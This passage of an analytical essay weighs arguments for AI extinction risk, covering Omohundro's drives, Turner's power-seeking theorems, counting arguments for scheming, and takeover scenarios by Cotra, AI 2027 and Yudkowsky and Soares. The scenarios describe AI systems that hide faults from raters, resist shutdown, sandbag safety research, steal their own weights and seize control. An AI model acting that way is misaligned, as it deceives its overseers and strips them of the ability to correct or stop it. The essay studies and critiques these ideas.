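Ord and colleagues used particle colliders, which smash particles together at close to the speed of light, as their main test case. Before the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) opened near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that it would create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. People had earlier worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State might produce a clump of "strange matter" that would turn everything it touched into more strange matter. The colliders' designs were public, but nobody had ever seen a black hole of that kind or a piece of strange matter.

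Physicists looked for a natural equivalent of collider collisions. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can reach. If such collisions destroyed worlds, astronomers should see evidence of it.

The argument has a gap, because whatever a cosmic ray creates on the Moon flies off at high speed, while a collider's head-on collisions could leave something slow enough to stay. The analysis of strange matter used for RHIC's safety report therefore relied on cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strange matter they made, and newly forming stars would absorb it. If it were dangerous, it would make those stars explode, so the number of exploding stars that astronomers see limits how often such collisions could produce it. The resulting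 estimate of the risk was below two in a billion for each year of operation.

The argument has about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the calculated risk.

In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the safety argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if planets were constantly being destroyed, anyone alive to consider the question would be on one that had survived. After correcting for this, they still put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year, so the argument's conclusion held.

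For black holes at the LHC, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano used several arguments in 2008, so that the failure of one would not be fatal:

- According to several physical theories, such a black hole would evaporate almost at once.
- If it did not evaporate, it would probably keep an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would then have been caught inside the Earth and other bodies long ago, and those bodies are still here.
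- If it were both stable and neutral, it would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

If each argument had a 1 percent chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. But real arguments are rarely fully independent, and these three share the same authors and some of the same physics.

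Giddings and Mangano published no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford, and objects that the chance of such a low estimate being wrong is much greater than the chance of disaster it gives. Ord and colleagues considered a more modest standard, under which society would accept a risk equal to 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They saw no good basis for a figure that low and wanted more analysis before the machine started.

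The LHC has since run for years without causing a catastrophe. That fits the physicists' conclusion, but it can't show which risk estimate was more accurate, because the Earth would almost certainly have survived whether the risk was one in a million or 10⁻⁴⁰.

### Mirror bacteria

The collider reviewers tried to show that something was safe. In December 2024, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists argued in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, could be dangerous. Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA uses right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium's molecules would have the opposite handedness. The scientists thought that making one was at least a decade away.

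Adamala and colleagues could still say a good deal about the danger of mirror bacteria. Chemistry works the same way if every molecule involved is reversed, so a mirror bacterium living on nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol, should grow just as its natural twin does. But immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so many of these defences would work poorly against a mirror bacterium. It might therefore spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. Adamala and colleagues did not calculate the probability of this, but they recommended that nobody create such an organism unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

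Later debate has been partly about whether a mirror bacterium could find enough usable food outside a laboratory, and partly about where research should stop. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists who work on them do not want a ban on mirror cells to end their research too. There is no outcome yet to compare with the warning itself, but biologists can already test some of the disputed steps without a mirror bacterium. For example, they can grow ordinary bacteria on glycerol or expose immune cells to mirror-image proteins.

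### Turbojets in 1930

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is the best-known scientist to base an argument on the fact that superintelligent AI does not exist yet. In 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he compared asking about AI safety to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. "Turbo-jets were not invented yet in 1930", he said, in remarks reported by Geo News' *What makes Meta scientist Yann LeCun so sure AI is absolutely safe?* Turbojets later became extremely reliable, and he expected the same of AI. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview from the same year, he said that making turbojets reliable took decades of fine-tuning and that nobody yet had a good design for a superintelligent system.

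The comparison is persuasive about how to make something safe, but much less so about whether something is dangerous. Engineers learned which alloys survive in a turbine by running turbines, and they could not have worked that out by thought alone in 1930. But the English engineer Frank Whittle applied for a turbojet patent in January 1930, seven years before his first engine ran, and anyone who read it could have worked out that hot, fast-spinning blades might break and that an aircraft without thrust would come down. LeCun himself told TIME that it takes little skill to imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to fail.

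The comparison also assumes that people will survive the early failures and learn from them. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died while aviation became safe. Each crash killed the people on one aircraft, and investigators could then help make later aircraft safer. LeCun believes AI will develop in the same way, with mistakes that may hurt some people but will not wipe out humanity. People who fear extinction dispute this, so the comparison cannot settle the question.

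LeCun also makes predictions about a machine that does not exist. He told TIME that developers could make such systems safe by building in objectives and guardrails that the systems could not violate. *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (Axios, 2026) reports that he was still calling fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive". He may be right, but if no one can show that superintelligence will be dangerous without a design for it, he can't show that it will be safe either.

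### Fences for a Tyrannosaurus

For comparison, Newport imagines a speaker who spends an hour at a bioethics conference explaining how to build fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would demand to know why the speaker expected cloned dinosaurs soon, and would laugh if the only answer was that genetics is moving fast. Newport says he will worry about the fences once someone convinces him that dinosaur cloning is close.

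Nobody has a living Tyrannosaurus, but a competent engineer could design a fence for one today, because fossil skeletons show roughly how heavy and strong the animal was. Newport's complaint is about priorities, since he considers the work a waste of time unless the animal is likely to arrive.

Steven, the safety researcher who replied under the essay, accepted the comparison but imagined tens of thousands of experts spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus. In his version, the optimists expected success in five years and the sceptics in fifteen, and some founders of the field thought the result might be human extinction. People should then certainly be giving talks about fences, he argued. He guessed that superintelligence had about an even chance of arriving within 20 years and noted that people routinely plan that far ahead for pensions and infrastructure. Another reader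 answered that such forecasts have a poor record, citing self-driving cars and fusion power.

Steven's reply answers Newport's point about priorities well, provided his description of the experts is roughly right. But neither of them addresses another problem with the comparison, which is that the fence designer has a skeleton to measure and nobody has anything similar for a superintelligence. Steven's nearest substitute is the human brain. He argues that brains work by some physical process, so a computer could in principle run the same process faster and on a larger scale. If he is right, machines at least as capable as people are possible, but an engineer could still learn much less about containing one from studying a brain than about containing a dinosaur from measuring its leg bone.

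### What could take the place of the finished program?

In the cases that went well, nobody needed the finished object to assess the danger. The physicists who studied the atmosphere knew how hot gas loses energy, and the collider reviewers could point to collisions that had already happened in nature. Adamala and colleagues have named a mechanism whose steps biologists can examine separately. AI scenarios have partial equivalents of all three.

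The closest parallel to atmospheric ignition is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a smarter one. Like a chain reaction, it can continue only if the ability gained from each improvement outweighs the added difficulty of the next. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could put an upper limit on what each fusion would contribute, but AI researchers have no agreed upper limit on how much a better program would speed up the next one. They can estimate the speedup from past progress, but that would be a best guess, like the one for Bravo's yield. Physics does limit how much any computer can do with a given amount of energy, but those limits are too far above present machines to be reassuring.

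As a natural precedent, Nielsen notes that humans have wiped out many species for convenience rather than out of malice, and that a superintelligence might do the same to humans. LeCun rejects the parallel. He told TIME that the urge to dominate comes from evolving in social hierarchies, and that orangutans are clever but lack it. This does not fully answer Nielsen's point, since people can destroy a forest's wildlife for farmland without wanting to dominate it. But the precedent depends on an assumption about the program's goals. Cosmic rays were a good stand-in for the LHC because both produce the same kind of collision, whereas nobody knows how much a future program would have in common with a human.

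Some AI scenarios have a known mechanism for the harm. Biologists can study an engineered virus, for example, as they study mirror bacteria. Nielsen is more worried that a superintelligence would discover cheap ways to cause ruin that nobody has thought of. His example of a danger hidden in nature until people stumbled on it is the Castle Bravo nuclear test. Even without the lithium story, the test is evidence that experts can be badly surprised, but we can't infer from it how likely the next surprise is or whether it would be large enough to kill everyone.

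People who warn of extinction also face a burden of proof that the 1946 physicists did not. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted to show safety, so they could assume the worst at every step. If even exaggerated reactions could not ignite the air, real ones could not either. Someone who assumes a program with unlimited skill and hostile goals, and finds that humanity would lose, has shown only that safety is unproven. To show that the danger is real, they would have to reach the same result from modest assumptions about the program.

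People may have to decide before anyone manages that. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching it. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either, and the paper argues that their case differs from AI only in degree. But the difference is large, because the engineers could name the part they feared would fail, a rubber seal in the booster rockets, and had seen damage to such seals on earlier flights. An AI scenario that doesn't name its program has no part to inspect. It needs some other premise that would be true of the program however people built it, just as the composition of the air was the same for every bomb. Some theorists have tried to prove such a premise for any system that pursues goals.

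## Can an argument about AI hold for any kind of program?

People who leave the program unnamed usually defend this by arguing that the danger comes from a program's abilities and goals, however it is built. Such an argument is design-neutral, meaning that it should hold for a neural network, a rule system or a hybrid. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the classic version in a 2008 paper, and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who had examined collider risks with Tegmark, did so in a 2012 paper.

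### The chess robot and the off switch

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, illustrates the idea with a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot plays no chess while it is off, so it should try to stop anyone from turning it off. The reasoning needs four assumptions:

- The robot chooses whichever action it expects to advance its goal most.
- It can predict what would follow if someone switched it off.
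- It would achieve less of its goal while off.
- It has no other goal that outweighs this one.

None of them involves a fear of death or an urge to dominate, so LeCun's point that such urges come from evolution doesn't answer Omohundro's argument. Omohundro's chess robot would protect its power supply, as it protects its queen, because losing either would make it less likely to win.

The argument extends to resources. Most goals take materials and computing power, as Omohundro argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), and a system can usually do better with more of them. He calls these tendencies drives. In the abstract of his 2008 paper, which he posted in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), he predicts them in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design". The designs the paper covers include neural networks, theorem provers and hand-written expert systems.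 But he defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. He concluded from these default tendencies that designers must take care.

### Programs that the argument misses

A chess program searches among chess positions, and its goal has no meaning anywhere else. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes this objection to Omohundro. More computing power would let the program look further ahead in the game, but no sequence of chess moves includes someone unplugging the computer. AlphaGo likewise beat Lee Sedol without representing anything beyond the Go board.

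This objection shows that Omohundro was wrong to apply his argument to systems "of any design." His robot differs from a chess program because he assumes it can predict what people might do to it, so the argument applies only to programs whose predictions cover the world they run in. Defenders can accept that limit without specifying a design, and the argument still covers the systems that worry people most. An LLM has learned about servers and off switches from its training text, and an LLM agent can run commands on a computer.

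The assumption that the robot has a goal is harder to repair. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) points out that "goal-directed" can mean several things. In the strictest sense, a system has a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and always takes the action with the highest expected number. Such a system has a reason to control anything that could affect the outcome. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both people, but they may still fight over the energy each needs.

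No physical machine can do all the calculations this requires, so real systems only approximate it. Grace describes a spectrum that starts with a thermostat and later includes an imaginary housekeeping robot that runs on a huge number of if-then reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. The robot could tidy a house reliably, but it would not search for strange new ways to do so, and it would protect its off switch only if someone had written a reflex for that.

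Buyers have reason to want systems further along the spectrum, because a system that makes its own plans saves them the work of planning. They also have reason to stop short of the far end. Grace notes that employers often prefer people who follow rules predictably to people who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. Where a future program falls on the spectrum will depend on how developers build and train it.

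### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom split the argument into two theses. One, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. Chess programs are a simple example. One part searches for moves that lead to a high score, and another part calculates the score. If a programmer reverses the scores, the first part will search just as skilfully for ways to lose.

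The thesis is a good answer to anyone who assumes that a superintelligence would be kind because it was wise. Even Gyges, whose essay *Counting Arguments and AI* attacks predictions of AI doom, considers the basic thesis roughly correct. But the thesis only establishes what is possible, not how likely a program people actually build is to have a harmful goal. An LLM also has no separate scoring code to reverse, because training shapes its abilities and behaviour in the same set of weights.

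Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that a few intermediate goals, such as survival and acquiring resources, would help a system achieve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Freedom from interference is another such goal, since a system that people can stop or reprogram may never finish its task. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky gave an extreme example in which an agent turns the whole planet into computers to prove a mathematical conjecture.

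### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove this intuition in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied agents that move between states of an environment and receive a numerical reward in each. A reward function gives the reward for each state, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. They asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

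Suppose an agent has two possible actions. Action A switches it off permanently, which is a single end state. Action B keeps it running and lets it settle permanently in one of three other end states. Nobody knows the rewards of the four end states, so assume that each is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, say between 0 and 1. The agent should choose A only if the off state has the highest reward. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so A is best with probability 1/4 and B with probability 3/4. If B led to 999 end states instead of three, B would be best with probability 99.9 percent.

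The theorem does not require rewards to be drawn at random. Suppose the off state has a reward of 9 and the other three have 5, 3 and 1, so that A is best. Swapping the 9 with the 5 makes B best. Swaps like this pair each reward function that favours A with a different one that favours B, so across all the ways to assign the same rewards to the states, B is best at least as often as A. The four rewards here can be assigned in 24 ways, and A is best in 6 of them and B in 18. Turner and colleagues proved that the same holds in larger environments, provided that one action's set of possible futures contains a relabelled copy of the other's.

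They also defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ) ÷ γ] × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The agent's current state is s, and R(s) is the reward for being in it, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer change it. V* is the highest total reward the agent can collect from that state. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the average is over all the reward functions the agent might have. In the example, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw between 0 and 1. A state from which the agent can pick any of the other three has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

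An action that brings more power is not always the better choice. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action gives access to three end states, and another leads more directly to two of the same three. The first action gives more power (3/4 versus 2/3), but it is better only if the end state that the second action can't reach has the highest reward, which happens one time in three. Otherwise, the second action reaches the best end state sooner.

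Their more intuitive example is the video game *Pac-Man*. The game ends if the player moves into a ghost, while staying alive leaves thousands of futures open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof does not mention neural networks or rules, so it is design-neutral in the strictest sense. It does rely on several other assumptions:

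- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent follows an optimal policy.
- Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave.
- For the general result about avoiding shutdown, only the agent's average reward over the very long run matters.
- "Most" reward functions means most ways of reassigning the rewards, with each way counted equally.

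Turner and colleagues acknowledged that real policies are rarely optimal, that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They only conjectured that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

The philosopher David Thorstad raised five challenges to theorems of this kind in *What power seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and developed his critique in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). One objection is that the result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. He imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If nine dream states with independent rewards replace the single off state in the small example, there are twelve end states, and the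 probability that B is best falls from 3/4 to 1/4.

Thorstad sees two ways to respond. If agents really would choose Dreamland, developers have an easy way to make them safe. If a clever agent would instead notice that the dream states are much alike and value them equally, then assigning them independent rewards was a mistake, and the same doubt applies to the states behind B. A defender might answer that a running machine can bring about far more differences that matter than one that is off. That is plausible, but which differences matter depends on the agent's goals, and the theorem was supposed to hold whatever those goals are.

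### From useful to catastrophic

Nothing in the example implies that any of the three states behind B harms anyone. In all three, the agent might be working for people. Thorstad distinguishes three claims that are easy to run together:

1. Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
2. Many agents would probably pursue power.
3. They would pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

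Only the third leads to an existential catastrophe. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. *Defending Alignment*, by Svarc, makes a similar point about a father who needs some resources to look after his children but is not always better off with more. Svarc argues that anyone who infers catastrophe from convergence would have to show that, for a wide range of plausible goals, seeking power is the system's best option all things considered, even if it destroys humanity.

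Dmitri Gallow's paper "Instrumental Divergence" uses formal methods to reach a related conclusion. By Thorstad's account, Gallow agrees that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. But removing humans could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow also argues that showing that an agent would seek power dangerously requires more substantial assumptions about its nature and motives.

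Some goals call for very little power. Grace mentions goals that are easy to satisfy and goals that concern only the near future. A robot that cares about winning one chess game this evening has much less reason to acquire a second power station than one that cares about winning every game for the next thousand years.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds at least some truth in the convergence claim, but concedes that it may predict little, because ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing its goals. For example, a port gives more power than a laboratory to an agent that wants to move goods, but less to one that wants to make drugs. He finds that the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could control everything would have both the port and the laboratory, so the ranking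 would no longer depend on which it needs.

This is a good reply to the complaint about ranking, since extinction scenarios usually concern agents of this sort. It doesn't answer Thorstad's point about the bank, because an agent that could take everything might still care too much about people to do it. Careful defenders accept that they need further premises. For example, in their survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) present dangerous power-seeking as likely "under certain assumptions".

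### Does the agent have to be optimal?

Other objections concern the requirement of an optimal policy, which no real system has. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli replaced that requirement with retargetability, which roughly means that changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent's choices towards different outcomes.

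The small example shows why this is enough. Suppose a clumsy agent reaches the best of the four end states 70 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. If the best state is behind B, the agent chooses B with probability 0.9. If the off state is best, it chooses B with probability 0.3. Over all possible rewards, the probability of B is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, which is again 3/4.

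An agent that ignored its rewards and picked an end state at random would also choose B three times out of four. The result therefore covers many more kinds of program than the original theorem did. But the 3/4 comes entirely from B leading to three of the four end states, and from treating all four alike. If developers trained the agent so that the off state had the highest reward in 95 cases out of 100, an optimal agent would choose B in only five.

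Turner later warned readers about applying his own results to trained systems. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his earlier post about the theorem, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He thought it gave a badly unrealistic picture of what reward does. In the theorem, the reward function is the agent's goal, whereas in training, reward is a signal that controls how much the procedure adjusts a network's weights. If people rate an LLM's answers, a high rating strengthens whatever in the network produced the answer, but the finished model doesn't necessarily have high ratings as its goal. Choosing reward functions at random is therefore a poor guide to the goals that training will produce.

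### Counting goals

The same problem is central to a dispute about scheming, which is when an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can gain power later. In a 2023 report, the researcher Joe Carlsmith discussed a counting argument for expecting scheming. According to this argument, a system that earns high reward honestly must have fairly specific goals, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because whatever it wants, it has a reason to behave well until training ends. In this sense there are more possible schemers than honest systems, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

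Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn arithmetic. They considered a network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers by training on 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. The number of functions that give the right answer for all 992 pairs has about 430 million digits, and almost all of them give wrong answers for nearly every other pair. If training picked at random among the functions that fit the 992 pairs, the network would fail on new problems. In practice, such networks do learn to add pairs they were not trained on.

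Turner endorsed this criticism in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), but added that it only removes one common reason to expect scheming and doesn't prove scheming impossible. A commenter objected that the people best known for counting arguments had never endorsed counting functions. One of those people, Evan Hubinger, who later backed Coxon's warning, agreed that counting functions is invalid and said his own arguments had counted other things, such as the settings of a network's weights.

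Counting functions can give the opposite result from counting settings of the weights. Suppose that a million settings produce correct addition, while 1,000 faulty functions come from only ten settings each. The faulty functions then outnumber the correct one by 1,000 to 1, but the settings that produce correct addition outnumber the faulty settings by 100 to 1.

Hubinger's version is therefore a better argument, but it now depends on the program's design, since different networks have different weights and a rule system has none. Turner also replied that nobody understands the possible settings of a large network well enough to do this count for goals, and by his account Hubinger agreed.

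In his reply, Carlsmith asked readers to imagine a superintelligent model that has just been trained on varied, long tasks. The model understands how its training works, and it earns high reward because it is pursuing some goal. It is reasonable to be unsure what that goal is, and to take scheming seriously as one possibility. But his description already specifies a good deal about the training, and any answer would have to use those details.

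### How training changes the odds

Gyges makes a broader version of the same criticism. Yudkowsky and others at his institute have often stressed that the space of possible minds is vast and that few of those minds would share human values. Gyges replies that developers don't draw minds from this space at random. They start with human data and existing systems, and change them step by step. Grace similarly notes that almost no possible arrangements of pixels look like a face, yet networks trained on photographs produce convincing faces and rarely omit a feature such as the nose.

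Thorstad objects to the swaps in Turner's theorem on the same grounds. He would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her, and he doesn't think he could easily have had the opposite preference. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do to her would increase the number of bad preferences he could have had, but it would barely change how likely he was to have one.

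These replies give reason to think that training is less likely to produce a random goal, but they do not show that the goal will be safe. Some training involves little human material, and Gyges concedes that a system trained only on pure mathematics, or perhaps by competing against an adversary, might learn few human values and be hard to guide towards them. Grace's comparison with faces also fails for a schemer, which could imitate human values perfectly during training.

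Thorstad describes a simple agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. He thinks an LLM is much less likely to make that mistake, because it has learned from text on almost every subject and can explain why it is a mistake. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether a model acts on what it can explain. Whatever they find, his comparison depends on what kinds of program the agent and the LLM are.

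Some defenders of extinction scenarios accept that their argument depends on the kind of program. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that future AI will be ruthless unless researchers make a conceptual breakthrough, but it bases this on a particular type of AI that its author expects to differ from today's. The author thinks researchers who focus on LLMs are far too optimistic. They disagree about which kind of program is coming, and an argument meant to hold for any kind could not settle that.

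### Which premises need a design?

| Premise | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| A highly capable program could have a goal that is harmful to humans | No design needed, but this only shows that such a program is possible |
| Staying on and gaining resources would help with most ambitious, long-term goals | No design needed, because this is about the goals and the world |
| The program can predict and plan around what people do to it | An ability that a scenario can assume for any design, though programs such as AlphaGo lack it |
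| The program pursues its goals consistently, even in unfamiliar situations | Design and training |
| Its goals give human survival too little weight to restrain it | Design and training |
| It could overcome human resistance | Its abilities, the resources it can reach and people's defences |

Defenders don't need to name a design to show that a program meeting the last four conditions would be dangerous. Critics are wrong if they think nobody can learn anything about such a program before knowing how it works. But the probability that a real program will meet the fourth and fifth conditions depends on how people build and train it, so anyone who claims that extinction is likely has to say something about the kind of program they expect.

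## Which scenarios do name the kind of program, and what does naming it change?

Several of the best-known scenarios do name the kind of program, although some critics say that none do. Some writers describe the program in detail, including how its developers would train it. Others specify only a broad family of designs, and a few leave the design out on purpose. Five texts cover most of this range.

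Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes several routes to a superintelligent system without committing to one. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Cotra, 2022) specifies a single large neural network. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) follows a series of LLM agents month by month. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, 2025) describes a fictional program called Sable (reviewed in Lawfare by Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) leaves the design open and examines how safeguards might fail.

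| Text | Kind of program | How developers make it | Harm pathway | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Several, including AI software and a human brain copied into a computer | Differs by route | The system cooperates while it is weak and takes control once it is strong | Which route succeeds, and when |
| Cotra | One large neural network | Prediction, then imitation of people, then rewards on many tasks | Many copies take over research, escape human control and seize power | What the network wants, and whether this training can produce such a capable system |
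| *AI 2027* | LLM agents, then a successor with a new design | Text prediction, then instruction-following, then nearly constant training on hard tasks | Misaligned agents build a successor that serves them, and it wins people's trust | The successor's design, and the agents' exact goals |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, as described by Kraus | Anything built with methods remotely like today's | Automatic adjustment of billions of weights | Sable steals its own weights, starts a pandemic and makes itself superintelligent | When it arrives, and what it wants |
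| Sienicki and Sienicki | Unspecified | Unspecified | Several, including misalignment, misuse and careless or competitive deployment | The design, and the probability of each step |

### Cotra's network

Cotra imagines a company called Magma that wants to automate scientific research. Its network, Alex, receives images of a computer screen and produces keystrokes. Magma first trains Alex to predict what comes next in text and video, and then to imitate what people do at a computer. Finally, Magma uses reinforcement learning, which means it sets Alex a wide variety of tasks, such as writing software and giving business advice, and adjusts the weights to make highly rated actions more likely.

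The danger comes from mistakes in the ratings. Suppose Alex writes a program with a fault that the human raters cannot see. If Alex earns a higher rating by hiding the fault than by reporting it, training will favour hiding it. Cotra expects a very capable network to work out how people produce its ratings, including their biases, and to look safe whenever they are watching. Later, Magma runs many copies of Alex on research that people can no longer follow. She argues that Alex could then get more of what it wants, whether high ratings or something else, by seizing control than by obeying. If Magma caught and penalised an early attempt, Alex might only learn to wait for a better chance.

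Cotra thinks a takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold:

- AI companies race to build the most powerful models they can.
- This type of training, on a large enough scale, produces models that can advance science by themselves.
- Companies take only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

She finds the second assumption plausible and adopts the other two to simplify the discussion. She calls the story "very unlikely to come to pass" in its exact form. She expects slower progress and more division of labour between specialised models, but thinks her conclusion would still hold.

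Because Cotra names the training method, engineers can see what they might change, which they could not have learned from a warning about "AI" in general. She suggests that developers could give feedback on the network's internal computation as well as its results, or find ways for human supervision to keep up with its abilities. Neither method had produced a leading model when she wrote.

### From Agent-1 to Agent-5

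*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents help build their own successors. Agent-1 learns to predict internet text, then to follow instructions and a written set of principles. Agent-2 trains almost continuously on video games, coding problems and research tasks. In March 2027, Agent-3 gains a new way of thinking called neuralese.

An ordinary LLM does its longer reasoning by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back. It writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each one carries at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6, bits of information. An LLM that uses neuralese instead feeds lists of several thousand numbers back into its own network. Each list could carry more than 1,000 times as much information as a token, but people could no longer follow the LLM's reasoning by reading it.

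Kokotajlo and his co-authors forecast that neuralese would become worthwhile by April 2027, but they also consider what would happen if it did not. Developers might train written reasoning to look harmless, which would also hide problems. But if the first systems to automate AI research still reason in mostly honest English, people will notice misalignment much more easily, and the story becomes "importantly different and more optimistic". So the probability of harm in this scenario depends partly on how the program is designed to reason.

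OpenBrain trains Agent-4 mainly to succeed at difficult tasks, and Agent-4 comes to care more about success and AI progress than about the company's principles. One piece of evidence is that copies of Agent-4 do better on some safety research when researchers add random noise to them, as if Agent-4 had been using its intelligence to do that work badly. In the darker of the scenario's two endings, a committee lets Agent-4 carry on despite this evidence, and it designs Agent-5 to serve its own interests.

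Kokotajlo and his co-authors call Agent-5 "arguably a completely new paradigm", though it still involves neural networks. In the darker ending, Agent-4 rewrites much of the network as readable code, making Agent-5 a hybrid system. Agent-5 gains influence through good advice and ordinary lobbying. By mid-2030 the AI agents have killed all humans to make room for solar panels and data centres, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* (2026). The scenario precisely describes the programs that first slip out of control but only sketches the one that finally takes over.

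The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have moved in both directions. When the scenario appeared in April 2025, they put 2027 as the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with human-level abilities across the board), though the median estimates were somewhat later. By January 2026, they put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and had moved superintelligence to 2034, the Irish Examiner reported. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) then found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and Lifland and Kokotajlo raised that figure to about 75 percent in July.

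Meanwhile, the forecast dates had begun to move earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. The term roughly means AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. These revisions change when the agents are expected to arrive but do not test whether they would be misaligned.

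### Sable, and an analysis with no design

Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". They say that developers grow such systems rather than craft them, because an automatic procedure sets billions of weights and nobody can work out the system's behaviour by reading them. The claim would cover almost any large neural network of the present type, whether or not it was an LLM, but not a rule system that engineers understood line by line.

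Newport complained that Yudkowsky, in an interview, never explained how anyone would build a superintelligence. According to Kraus, his book argues that companies are trying to build one and could profit from it, that AI could speed up AI research, and that no law of physics keeps machines below the human level. These are reasons to think somebody will succeed, but they do not specify a design.

In the story, Sable gets past its safeguards, secretly copies itself and gains access to biological laboratories. It starts a pandemic, improves itself into a superintelligence and invents microscopic factories that can reproduce. Many of these steps depend on what people do. Sable's developers do no real safety testing, and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. Kraus finds the behavior of the developers and agencies unrealistic, and a fuller description of Sable's network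 would not answer that criticism.

Sienicki and Sienicki build their analysis around such conditions. For a system acting on its own, they consider its capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, how long it can keep operating, and how well it can plan around opposition. They add misalignment and the weakness of safeguards. The same model may be harmless in a sealed test and dangerous with permission to run a company's servers, much as the harm from a recidivism score depends on what a judge does with it. They write the risk as a function of these factors but do not specify the function or how to measure the factors. Their framework can therefore help an investigator decide what to examine, but it cannot produce an estimate. They explicitly decline to predict that AI will eliminate humanity.

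### Sorting scenarios by who is responsible

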